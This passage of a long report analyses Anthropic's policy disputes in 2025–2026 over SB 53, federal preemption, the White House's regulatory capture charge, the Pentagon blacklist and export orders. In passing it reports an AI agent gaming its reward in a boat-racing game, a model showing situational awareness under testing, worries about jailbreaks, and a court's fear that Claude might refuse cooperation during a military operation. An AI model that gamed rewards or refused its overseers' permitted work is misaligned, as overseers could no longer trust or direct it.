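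This separation limits what California can enforce. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments, but the law penalises broken commitments only if they are in the legally required framework. If Anthropic makes a promise only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, it can drop that promise without publishing the justification that SB 53 requires for a change to the framework. It could still be penalised for misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

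Anthropic's position on later state laws is less explicit. Neither its endorsement of SB 53 nor its compliance announcement mentions New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in amended form in December 2025. The version the legislature had passed, like SB 53, required safety frameworks and incident reports, and Anthropic's arguments for SB 53 apply equally to those requirements. But it is unclear from those arguments whether Anthropic would accept that version's much larger fines, of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

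In December Anthropic asked Congress to pass a transparency law "to ensure consistency across the country". It summarized that law much as it had in July, again without mentioning cyberattacks or the reporting of safety incidents. If Congress had enacted only what was in that summary and overridden SB 53, frontier developers would have had fewer duties than they already had in California.

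## The administration's attacks and the charge of regulatory capture

Trump administration officials were complaining about Anthropic before Amodei published his essay against the moratorium, and their complaints went beyond its lobbying. Albergotti, who revealed the lobbying on May 30, 2025, also described a recent White House meeting where officials objected that the company had hired people who had worked for President Biden. Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra had joined its staff, and Ben Buchanan was advising it. Buchanan had helped design Biden's limits on exports of advanced chips, and he opposed the administration's new agreement to let Gulf states buy them. White House staff also disliked Amodei's prediction that AI would wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

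The dispute stayed mostly private until October, when David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked Anthropic on X. Sacks was responding to an essay by Clark, the company's head of policy, rather than to SB 53, which Newsom had signed two weeks earlier.

### Clark's essay and Sacks's reply

Clark had given the essay as a speech at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and published it on October 13 as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are only clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark said, people who turn on the light find "a real and mysterious creature".

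Clark's evidence came partly from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before. The tests found more signs of situational awareness, meaning that the model sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI tool. Clark said his argument did not depend on whether the model was conscious. He also worried that AI systems had begun to write parts of the code that companies use to build the next systems, and he could not rule out that a later system would have its own ideas about how to design its successor.

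Clark's policy proposals were mild by comparison. He wanted AI companies to listen more to unions, religious leaders and the public, and he wanted the public to demand data from the companies about jobs, mental health and misaligned models. He named no bill and did not mention the moratorium. But he expected "some crisis", thought that a public crisis gives politicians "air cover for more ambitious things", and wanted a transparency regime in place before it came. An opponent of regulation could see this as a plan for turning fear into law, though it could also be sensible advice about preparing for an emergency.

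On October 14, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Regulatory capture happens when a firm shapes regulation to serve its own interest, for instance by burdening its competitors.

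Clark told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing" because Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In a reply to Sacks on X, which Mowshowitz reprints in *AI #138 Part 2*, Clark compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. He argued that simple federal rules now would make a harsh reaction less likely later, and he thought nuclear power had suffered from such a reaction. He ended by offering to work with Sacks.

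### The other grievances

The next day, Bloomberg columnist Lee (2025) described the post in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* as the latest sign of frustration that had been building for months. Sacks denied targeting the company, writing that "nothing could be further from the truth," and pointed out that the White House had just approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. He said Anthropic had chosen to present itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration".

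Crypto News Navigator's *OpenAI aligns with Trump while Anthropic fights regulation* lists the examples Sacks gave: Amodei had compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" during the 2024 election and endorsed Kamala Harris, Anthropic had published op-eds against the moratorium and the administration's chip exports, and it had hired Biden officials to run its policy work. Sacks told the company not to "whine to the media" about being a target when the administration had only expressed a disagreement.

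Sacks's denial that the administration was targeting Anthropic was plausible in October 2025 if "targeting" means using government power. The Defense Department had signed a two-year, $200 million agreement with the company in July, and other agencies could buy Claude for a dollar. The government's moves against Anthropic in 2026 do not show what Sacks intended in October. But Sacks, a senior official, had publicly accused the company of manipulating the law for profit, which is more than a disagreement about policy.

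Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, joined in that week, mainly criticising AI safety organisations. He thought they employed smart people who did good technical work but lacked "epistemic humility" and a range of views. He asked how many of their staff put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10 percent, and why Open Philanthropy and similar funders paid for most forecasts of AI progress. Nolan reported that he also accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California.

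That last accusation was an argument for preemption, and it applied to Anthropic too, since Clark had called SB 53 a blueprint for the country. Krishnan's questions about the safety groups were better than Sacks's post, and some of the groups' allies said so. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, conceded that AI forecasters had probably drawn on too few kinds of expertise and that safety advocates had influenced the Biden administration. Neither point bears on whether Anthropic wanted regulation to hurt competitors.

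On October 20 Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He acknowledged that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. He then wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

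SB 53 has nothing to do with the political views of AI models. Sacks had made the "woke AI" argument about a different law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, in *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, an episode of All-In, the podcast he co-hosts. He imagined a loan officer who uses AI to judge mortgage applications by credit rating and savings, not race. If one racial group still received fewer loans, Colorado could hold both the lender and the AI developer responsible. Sacks thought developers could comply only by adjusting their models to favour certain groups. This is a serious objection to Colorado's law, which passed in May 2024, but Sacks did not show that Anthropic had supported that law.

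### Amodei's statement of October 21

Amodei replied the next day without naming Sacks. He quoted Vice President JD Vance approvingly, listed Anthropic's government contracts and its support for the AI Action Plan, and offered to work with "anyone of any political stripe". He described the moratorium as a "single proposed amendment" that Anthropic and many other organisations had respectfully disagreed with.

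The table sets out the complaints of May and October beside his answers.

| Complaint | Did it concern the moratorium? | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying and writing against the moratorium | Yes | The provision blocked state action without offering a federal alternative |
| Support for state AI laws | Indirectly, because the moratorium would have blocked them | Congress was too slow, and SB 53 spared startups |
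| "Woke AI" | Indirectly, because Sacks expected Democratic states to require it | Two outside studies gave no reason to single out Claude as biased |
| Opposition to chip exports | No | Selling chips to China was the real risk to American leadership |
| Former Biden officials on its payroll | No | Anthropic hired from both parties and had former Trump officials among its advisers |
| The "feudal warlord" remark and the Harris endorsement | No, both came in 2024 | None |
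| The forecast of job losses | No | None |

Amodei was right that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many issues, but they disagreed on more than the moratorium. In his own statement, he opposed selling chips to China and cited the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley in support. He also treated the moratorium as a minor item in a large bill, although preemption was what the administration and most of the industry most wanted from Congress on AI. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* named it as the point of friction and said Anthropic had not changed any of its positions but was having to do damage control.

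Anthropic would probably have annoyed the White House even if it had kept quiet about the moratorium, because of the remark about Trump, the former Biden officials and the argument over chips. Sacks brought up the Biden officials again in March 2026, in a post that drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media watchdog. The accusation of regulatory capture, however, depends on the state laws that the moratorium would have blocked.

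In November 2025 Sacks extended the accusation to the whole AI safety movement, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced much of the movement's money to a few rich donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers those donors talk about.

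### Anthropic's share in the state laws

Sacks himself supplied some of the best figures for checking whether Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation. On the All-In episode, recorded shortly after Newsom signed SB 53, he said that legislators in all 50 states had introduced AI bills in 2025, more than 1,000 in total, and that 118 had become law. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and Mowshowitz could remember no other state bill that it had endorsed outright.

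The rush of state AI laws had also started without Anthropic. States passed about 100 in 2024, when Anthropic's best-known intervention was to ask California to weaken SB 1047.

Most of the bills dealt with subjects that Anthropic rarely discussed, such as deepfakes, insurance, rents and hiring. Few resembled SB 53, though The New Republic reports that New York adopted a similar law and that legislators in Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois were considering others. If warnings about weapons and uncontrollable models had driven the states to act, more of their bills would have been about those dangers. Legislators seem to have responded to voters' concerns instead. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) cites a study which found that American voters cared more about job losses and deepfakes than about catastrophes caused by AI.

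A count of bills can understate a company's influence, because one California law may matter more than fifty minor ones elsewhere. But other people did most of the work on the frontier safety laws too. Wiener wrote both California bills. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Encode, a nonprofit that Sneha Revanur founded, helped pass the California and New York laws and fight federal preemption, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

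Sacks could have made a better argument by pointing out that Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium helped keep every state AI law enforceable, including laws Anthropic disliked. But Republican senators and state officials did much more to defeat the moratorium. On the podcast, Sacks blamed the lack of Republican support partly on anger at big technology companies for censoring conservatives, and he called that anger justifiable.

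Sacks was much gentler with those Republicans than with Anthropic. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues in *The Devil You Know* that Sacks could attack safety advocates without starting a fight among Republicans because the party has "no AI safety senators". Dismissing worries about jobs or children in the same way would have offended powerful members of his own party. This is Leicht's interpretation, but it fits the fight over the moratorium. Blackburn and Hawley had openly helped defeat Sacks's preferred policy, but he accused Anthropic of causing the state laws instead.

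### Who would bear the cost

Anthropic did ask for regulation. Whether this counts as regulatory capture depends partly on whether the rules would have hurt its competitors more than Anthropic itself.

Reason assumed in June 2025 that they would, and argued that the public should be sceptical whenever the head of an established company calls for more regulation. Regulation often does favour large companies, because if a rule costs every company about the same amount, a large company can spread the cost over more sales.

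If complying with SB 53 cost each large developer $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million, roughly the law's threshold, and less than a tenth of 1 percent for Anthropic, which has about $7 billion. The law therefore favours Anthropic over the smallest companies that face its full requirements. But 1 percent of revenue would not drive a company out of the market, and a startup that trains no frontier model pays nothing.

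Sacks was more worried about other states passing their own laws. He said on the podcast that SB 53 alone would be a lot of red tape but "wouldn't be so bad", while fifty states with their own forms and deadlines would be "a trap for startups". Fifty copies of SB 53 would still exempt almost every startup, so this objection applies only if other states write broader laws. Sacks expected that they would, calling SB 53 "the camel's nose under the tent" and saying Wiener's allies had 17 more AI bills ready. That is a reason to oppose those bills, and Anthropic might well have opposed many of them too.

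Amodei answered the accusation about startups by pointing out that tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers, and that harming them "makes no sense for us". This is a good answer for startups that build products with Claude, but a weaker one for those that train their own models, because they compete with Anthropic. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal would have fully covered some mid-sized labs that SB 53, California's law, mostly spares, so on that point the law protects Anthropic's smaller competitors better than the proposal would have.

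Either version would have burdened Google DeepMind and OpenAI the least, since they already published safety frameworks and could easily afford to write more.

Anthropic was already doing most of what SB 53 requires. Critics can fairly see an advantage in this, because the law added little to Anthropic's costs while forcing less open companies to catch up. But before the law, Anthropic was paying for its disclosures voluntarily, and a competitor could save time and money by publishing less. From this point of view, the law removed a disadvantage Anthropic had accepted by being more open.

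Which description is fairer depends on whether the disclosures are useful. If they help the public, it is reasonable to require them of every large developer, and the companies that already publish them will find it easiest to comply. If they are useless, the law forces competitors to waste money on paperwork that Anthropic was already producing by choice. The law also exposes Anthropic to new penalties, since California can now fine it for breaking its own safety framework.

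### Permission to release a model

By March 2026 Sacks had left his post as AI adviser and become co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology. On the March 27 episode of All-In he said Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime", in which companies would have to ask Washington before releasing a model or selling AI chips anywhere in the world. MRC Free Speech America published his remarks.

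This did not accurately describe what Anthropic had proposed for AI models in 2025. Its transparency standard did not let the government delay or stop a release, and neither does SB 53. Sacks had a stronger case on chips, because Anthropic had long supported export controls. But those controls mainly affect chip makers and foreign buyers, and they could leave more chips for new American AI companies.

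His description of the model rules became more accurate in June 2026, when Anthropic proposed that the federal government test the most powerful models and block dangerous ones. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that only rich companies such as Anthropic could afford independent testing, and that smaller firms would be hurt by restrictions on open models, whose published weights anyone can run and modify. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a similar accusation when Anthropic warned about a cyberattack carried out with AI. Fortune reported that he told a senator alarmed by the warning, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture."

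The argument about open models has some force. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model if a test finds a problem after release. A developer that has published the weights cannot get them back, so a cautious regulator would probably be stricter with open models before release. A company like Anthropic that sells access to closed models could gain from that stricter treatment, even if the rules were sensible and not designed to help it.

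In August 2026, after criticism of Anthropic on All-In, Amodei defended its approach to regulation on X. He wrote that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that would slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, often by exempting companies below a revenue or spending threshold. Sacks replied that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted long waits for testing and approval while China moved ahead. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, sided mostly with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they have to follow many safety rules.

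The comparison with restaurants is limited because thousands of people can afford to open one despite the rules, while only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Kahn's better point was that rules may still be worth having even if they help large companies somewhat. Amodei argued in the same exchange that fair institutions can spread power instead of concentrating it. In the text of his post kept by the newsletter The Code, he compared them to courts, which he said can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. His argument would hold for a regulator that applied published standards equally. But a regulator that could hold back a model without giving reasons would concentrate power, and Anthropic could be among those harmed.

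### Anthropic's motive

Sacks's original accusation, that Anthropic was running a "strategy based on fear-mongering", implied intent. Several people who disagreed with one another about AI doubted that Anthropic's leaders were pretending. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from years of covering companies that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Zeff heard Clark's speech in person and thought it sounded genuine. An employee of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, who posts as Roon, called the leaders' sincerity obvious.

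These are impressions, but there is also older evidence in Clark's essay, which describes a blog post that he and Amodei published in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. They had trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, it learned to collect points by circling the same spot, crashing and catching fire. Amodei said the boat "explains the safety problem". Anthropic did not yet exist, so he and Clark cannot have adopted their concern about safety to protect its market share.

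Anthropic may sincerely believe its warnings and still benefit from them, since it sells itself as the careful AI company and talk of powerful, dangerous models makes its products sound impressive. 404 Media noted that many critics of the industry agree with Sacks about this, but said he and Elon Musk were poorly placed to make the complaint because both had gained influence over AI policy by working for the president. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried, but said in a video debate that by building AI anyway, the company "makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

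In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on All-In that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. If true, this would be more direct evidence of a commercial motive, but a secondhand remark from unnamed people is weak evidence. Anthropic's communications chief called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei had not denied it himself, though Amodei did write that he did not expect only one or a few companies to exist.

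Zeff thought a truly sophisticated strategy would not have made an enemy of the federal government. This counts somewhat against Sacks's charge, but companies can misjudge politics, and Albergotti had suggested in May that Anthropic might be better placed under the next president. Anthropic's policy requests are more informative. SB 1047 was a good opportunity for a company trying to keep out competitors, but Anthropic asked California to weaken the bill and later proposed a standard that exempted startups.

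In March 2026 Sacks allowed that Anthropic might have acted from ideology rather than to keep out competitors. He still called the result "a form of regulatory capture" because it helped big companies and created "moats" against newcomers. This accusation was much milder than the one he made in October. Under his March definition, a company could be guilty of regulatory capture for supporting any rule that is easier for large firms to follow, including most safety rules.

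His account of the effects also does not easily explain why Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft supported the moratorium in 2025. If a patchwork of state laws protected large AI companies from startups, these companies should have wanted to keep it. They sell more kinds of products than Anthropic and had more state laws to comply with, so their choice does not prove that state regulation was harmless to startups. But the companies with the most money to spend on compliance evidently did not think any protection from startups was worth the expense.

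## What breaking with industry cost Anthropic and what it gained

The federal government kept approving and buying Anthropic's products in the months after the company opposed the moratorium. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's later lawsuit against the Defense Department, records the sequence. In June 2025, the month of Amodei's essay, the department and the General Services Administration cleared Claude to handle the most sensitive kinds of unclassified data. In July the department signed its agreement with Anthropic for up to $200 million. In August the General Services Administration agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of government.

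Officials had been preparing some approvals for a long time, including Anthropic's clearance for classified work, which took 18 months of vetting. The approvals are therefore weak evidence of how the White House felt that summer. But the administration let them go through when it could have held them up to punish Anthropic for its lobbying.

Anthropic lost some goodwill, partly because it opposed the moratorium. The Information cited both that opposition and Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials. In June 2025 Anthropic came close to hiring a Republican to run its government relations, but instead promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. That decision, which had nothing to do with state AI laws, is unlikely to have helped Anthropic in Washington.

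### The Pentagon blacklist

The serious break came in February 2026, over a military contract. In the autumn of 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had begun talks with Anthropic about a new use of Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal weapons that work without human control.

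Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them.

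Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the afternoon of February 27 to accept. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to end all business with it.

The stated cause was the contract, and most of the evidence supports that. In January Hegseth had ordered an "any lawful use" clause for all the department's AI contracts, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors too. The department also complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", but this referred to Anthropic's criticism of the department's views on using AI. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the court found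 that the government had punished Anthropic for speech defending its two restrictions.

The evidence for a link to preemption is circumstantial. Trump called Anthropic a "woke" company, as Sacks had done in October when he attacked its support for state laws. On February 12, while the contract talks were going badly, Anthropic announced a large gift to a group that opposes preemption. Hegseth might have been more patient with a company the White House liked. Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", and earlier disputes could well have contributed to that view of the company. But the moratorium was only one of those disputes, and nobody has shown that it changed the decision.

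Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin, who heard the California case, suspended the blacklisting in March and ruled in August that it was illegal retaliation. She pointed out that the department kept seeking a contract with Anthropic immediately after calling it a danger.

In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. The majority held that the statute does not require a bad motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors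 do for it, but that the ruling does not stop other agencies from using Claude.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

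### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreign nationals working for Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which called the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

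The government did not publish the order, so accounts of its reasons come from other sources. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had worried about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Commerce withdrew the restrictions on June 30.

Two days before the order, Anthropic had publicly urged Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law, as Reuters reported. Security concerns explain the order better than retaliation does, despite the suspicious timing. The administration was already worried about these models before Anthropic made its statement. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported in May that the earlier Mythos preview had alarmed officials, who opposed Anthropic's plan to give it to about 120 companies instead of 50. They were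 also considering a formal review of new models before release. Commerce also lifted the order even though Anthropic had not changed its position on state laws.

If this is right, the shutdown happened partly because officials had begun to share Anthropic's fears about powerful models. A company that warns the government about its own products may persuade officials to act on its warnings, which is a different kind of risk from the one Sacks's attacks had posed.

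### A partial reconciliation

Trump told Axios in June 2026 that he had begun to see Anthropic as a national security threat the previous week. He no longer did, and he thought the company had "behaved very responsibly" after the export order, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

By then the officials who had attacked Anthropic over state laws were losing influence. Sacks had left his post as AI adviser in March, saying he had reached the end of his term as a special government employee, which is limited by law. There is no evidence that the quarrel with Anthropic played a part. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Krishnan was also preparing to leave and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was among those taking over.

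In September Lutnick said in an interview, "We trust Anthropic." He added, "They've done what we asked." Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) noted that Tom Brown, another co-founder, had taken a larger role in the company's dealings with the White House. But a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist the next day.

Lutnick's requests do not seem to have included support for preemption. In June, Anthropic had restated its conditions for overriding state laws, and in July it gave more money to the group fighting preemption. The administration could evidently work with a company that disagreed with it on preemption, at least after it came to need that company's models.

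### Rival political spending

In August 2025, a month after the Senate struck the moratorium, industry donors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), a16z founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors. The network wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

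Leading the Future would probably have existed without Anthropic. It followed the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024, and the lopsided Senate vote had given the AI industry a good reason to seek more allies in Congress. But Anthropic helped fund an opposing network, Public First.

On February 12, 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of that network (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic listed opposition to preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards" among the policies both organizations supported. It gave another $20 million in July. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money.

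Anthropic barred Public First Action from using either of the company's gifts to influence elections. This restriction matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's work on public education, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

The table compares the two networks in the 2026 midterms. The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

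| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position on state AI laws | Override them with one national rulebook | Keep them unless Congress passes stronger safeguards |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Stan cites a lower total of $79 million, from a tracker that counts only House and Senate races. Leading the Future's better record is also weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats.

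A few races are more informative because a candidate had written or defended state AI laws. The most expensive was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, ran. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not get a nominee who opposed regulation.

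The victory also lost Leading the Future donor support. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, later distanced himself from it. Meanwhile, Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's spending.

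Other legislators who wrote state AI laws did better. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel of Colorado both won seats in the House with Public First's help. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Rutinel had made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

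These results are good news for opponents of preemption, but Anthropic can claim only a small part of the credit. Democrats did well nationally. Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and communities across the country had grown angry about data centres. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's allies spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat whose nickname for her, "Data Center Darline", had little to do with state AI laws.

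Leading the Future's spokesman also had a point when he said after the election that AI regulation still needs 60 votes in the Senate. The new members can help block preemption, but they will have a much harder time passing the federal law Anthropic wants.

### Revenue, reputation and recruits

Anthropic's largest known losses came from its dispute with the Pentagon. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1.5 percent of the annual revenue the company was on track for in October 2025. A bigger worry was that private companies with military contracts might also stop using Claude.

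Anthropic gave two different accounts of how much the blacklisting would hurt it. Just after the blacklisting, Amodei told CBS News that the impact was "fairly small" and said, "We're gonna be fine" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’*). Less than two weeks later, in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Anthropic claimed irreparable harm and valued the contracts in doubt at hundreds of millions of dollars in the near term.

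The two accounts differ partly because Amodei wanted to reassure customers, while Anthropic had to show serious harm to get an urgent order from a judge. They also rest on different readings of the blacklist. Amodei assumed it covered only defence work, but Hegseth had forbidden contractors any commercial activity with Anthropic. Lin's order suspended the broader ban in March.

None of this money was a cost of opposing the moratorium, and there is no sign that customers or investors left because of that opposition. Reuters reported in June 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to go public, in what would be one of the most consequential market debuts in years. The company filed to do so on October 26, according to Fortune. Breaking with the industry did not ruin the business, but the company's policy positions shouldn't be credited for its growth, since most customers presumably chose Claude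 because it worked well.

There is no good direct evidence for or against Albergotti's suggestion that Anthropic's stand might help it recruit researchers. The protests at OpenAI over Brockman's donation suggest that some people in the field care how their company's leaders spend money on politics, but they don't show that anyone moved to Anthropic because of it.

Anthropic was on the popular side of the argument. A Pew survey found that 58 percent of American adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). But people who want AI companies regulated do not necessarily trust a company that agrees with them. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, speaking to Sledge about both networks' donors, said "these companies" had underestimated how much the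 public disliked data centres and AI that nobody had asked for.

Anthropic gained support, and perhaps respect, from some unlikely allies. When it challenged the blacklist, the Cato Institute and the trade group Chamber of Progress joined civil liberties organisations in FIRE, EFF and others' *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supported Anthropic's case and its right to argue with the government. Both groups disagreed with Anthropic about regulation. A Cato fellow had criticised Amodei's essay on the moratorium, and Chamber of Progress had opposed SB 53.

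### Alone again on open weights

No other leading developer joined Anthropic in opposing the moratorium in 2025, though some later accepted more oversight than they had wanted then. Platformer reported that in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models for testing. But they did so after Mythos had alarmed the government, and it was safer for them to do what officials wanted than to follow a competitor that had annoyed those officials.

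In July 2026 Anthropic again broke with the rest of the industry when it declined to sign a letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies urging Washington not to restrict open models. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The administration was considering measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of copying American models.

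Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied that the company had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He objected to a letter's claim that open models necessarily make AI safer. He wanted chip export controls, a crackdown on training models on the outputs of more advanced ones, and mandatory safety tests for the most capable models, open or closed.

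He also conceded that a ban would shield companies like his from competition. This makes the open-weights case harder for Anthropic than the moratorium, which it opposed in 2025 even though the measure would have relieved it of state regulation. In 2026 it stayed out of a campaign against restrictions that could have helped it. Still, refusing to sign a letter is mild dissent, and Amodei agreed with the signatories on their main request.

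Google and OpenAI, which also sell access to closed models, did not sign the letter until the weekend before Amodei's reply. The letter may have persuaded them, or they may have disliked being seen beside Anthropic as the only large companies missing from it. The episode suggests that other developers sometimes share Anthropic's doubts but are less willing to be alone in expressing them. It does not show that Anthropic's example in 2025 had made dissent easier.

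### What one company's record can show

The effects of Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium are hard to separate from those of its concurrent disputes over surveillance, weapons and chips. No comparable developer opposed the moratorium while staying out of those disputes, so there is no case to compare with Anthropic's.

Personal relations with Trump also matter, and they can change for reasons unrelated to policy. Fortune's *There’s a standard Trump playbook. Anthropic isn’t following it* (2026) contrasts Anthropic with Meta. Trump had called Facebook "an enemy of the people" after it suspended his accounts, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later courted him. An AI company that opposed preemption but flattered the president might have fared much better than Anthropic.

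Anthropic was also unusually hard to punish. Some officials were trying to get Mythos into more federal agencies while others were still trying to remove Anthropic's products from them. The company could afford two lawsuits against the government and $40 million in political donations. A smaller company with an ordinary product might have lost its contracts in 2025 without anyone at the White House regretting it. Companies that expected such treatment probably kept quiet, so there is no record of what would have happened to them if they had spoken up.

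## Anthropic's terms for overriding state law, from late 2025 to December 2026

In late 2025, months after the moratorium failed, House Republicans considered adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill. They pulled back even though the White House was pressing Congress for a single federal standard, according to Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium*. Hawley, Blackburn and Johnson, three of the Republican senators who had criticised the first moratorium, welcomed the decision.

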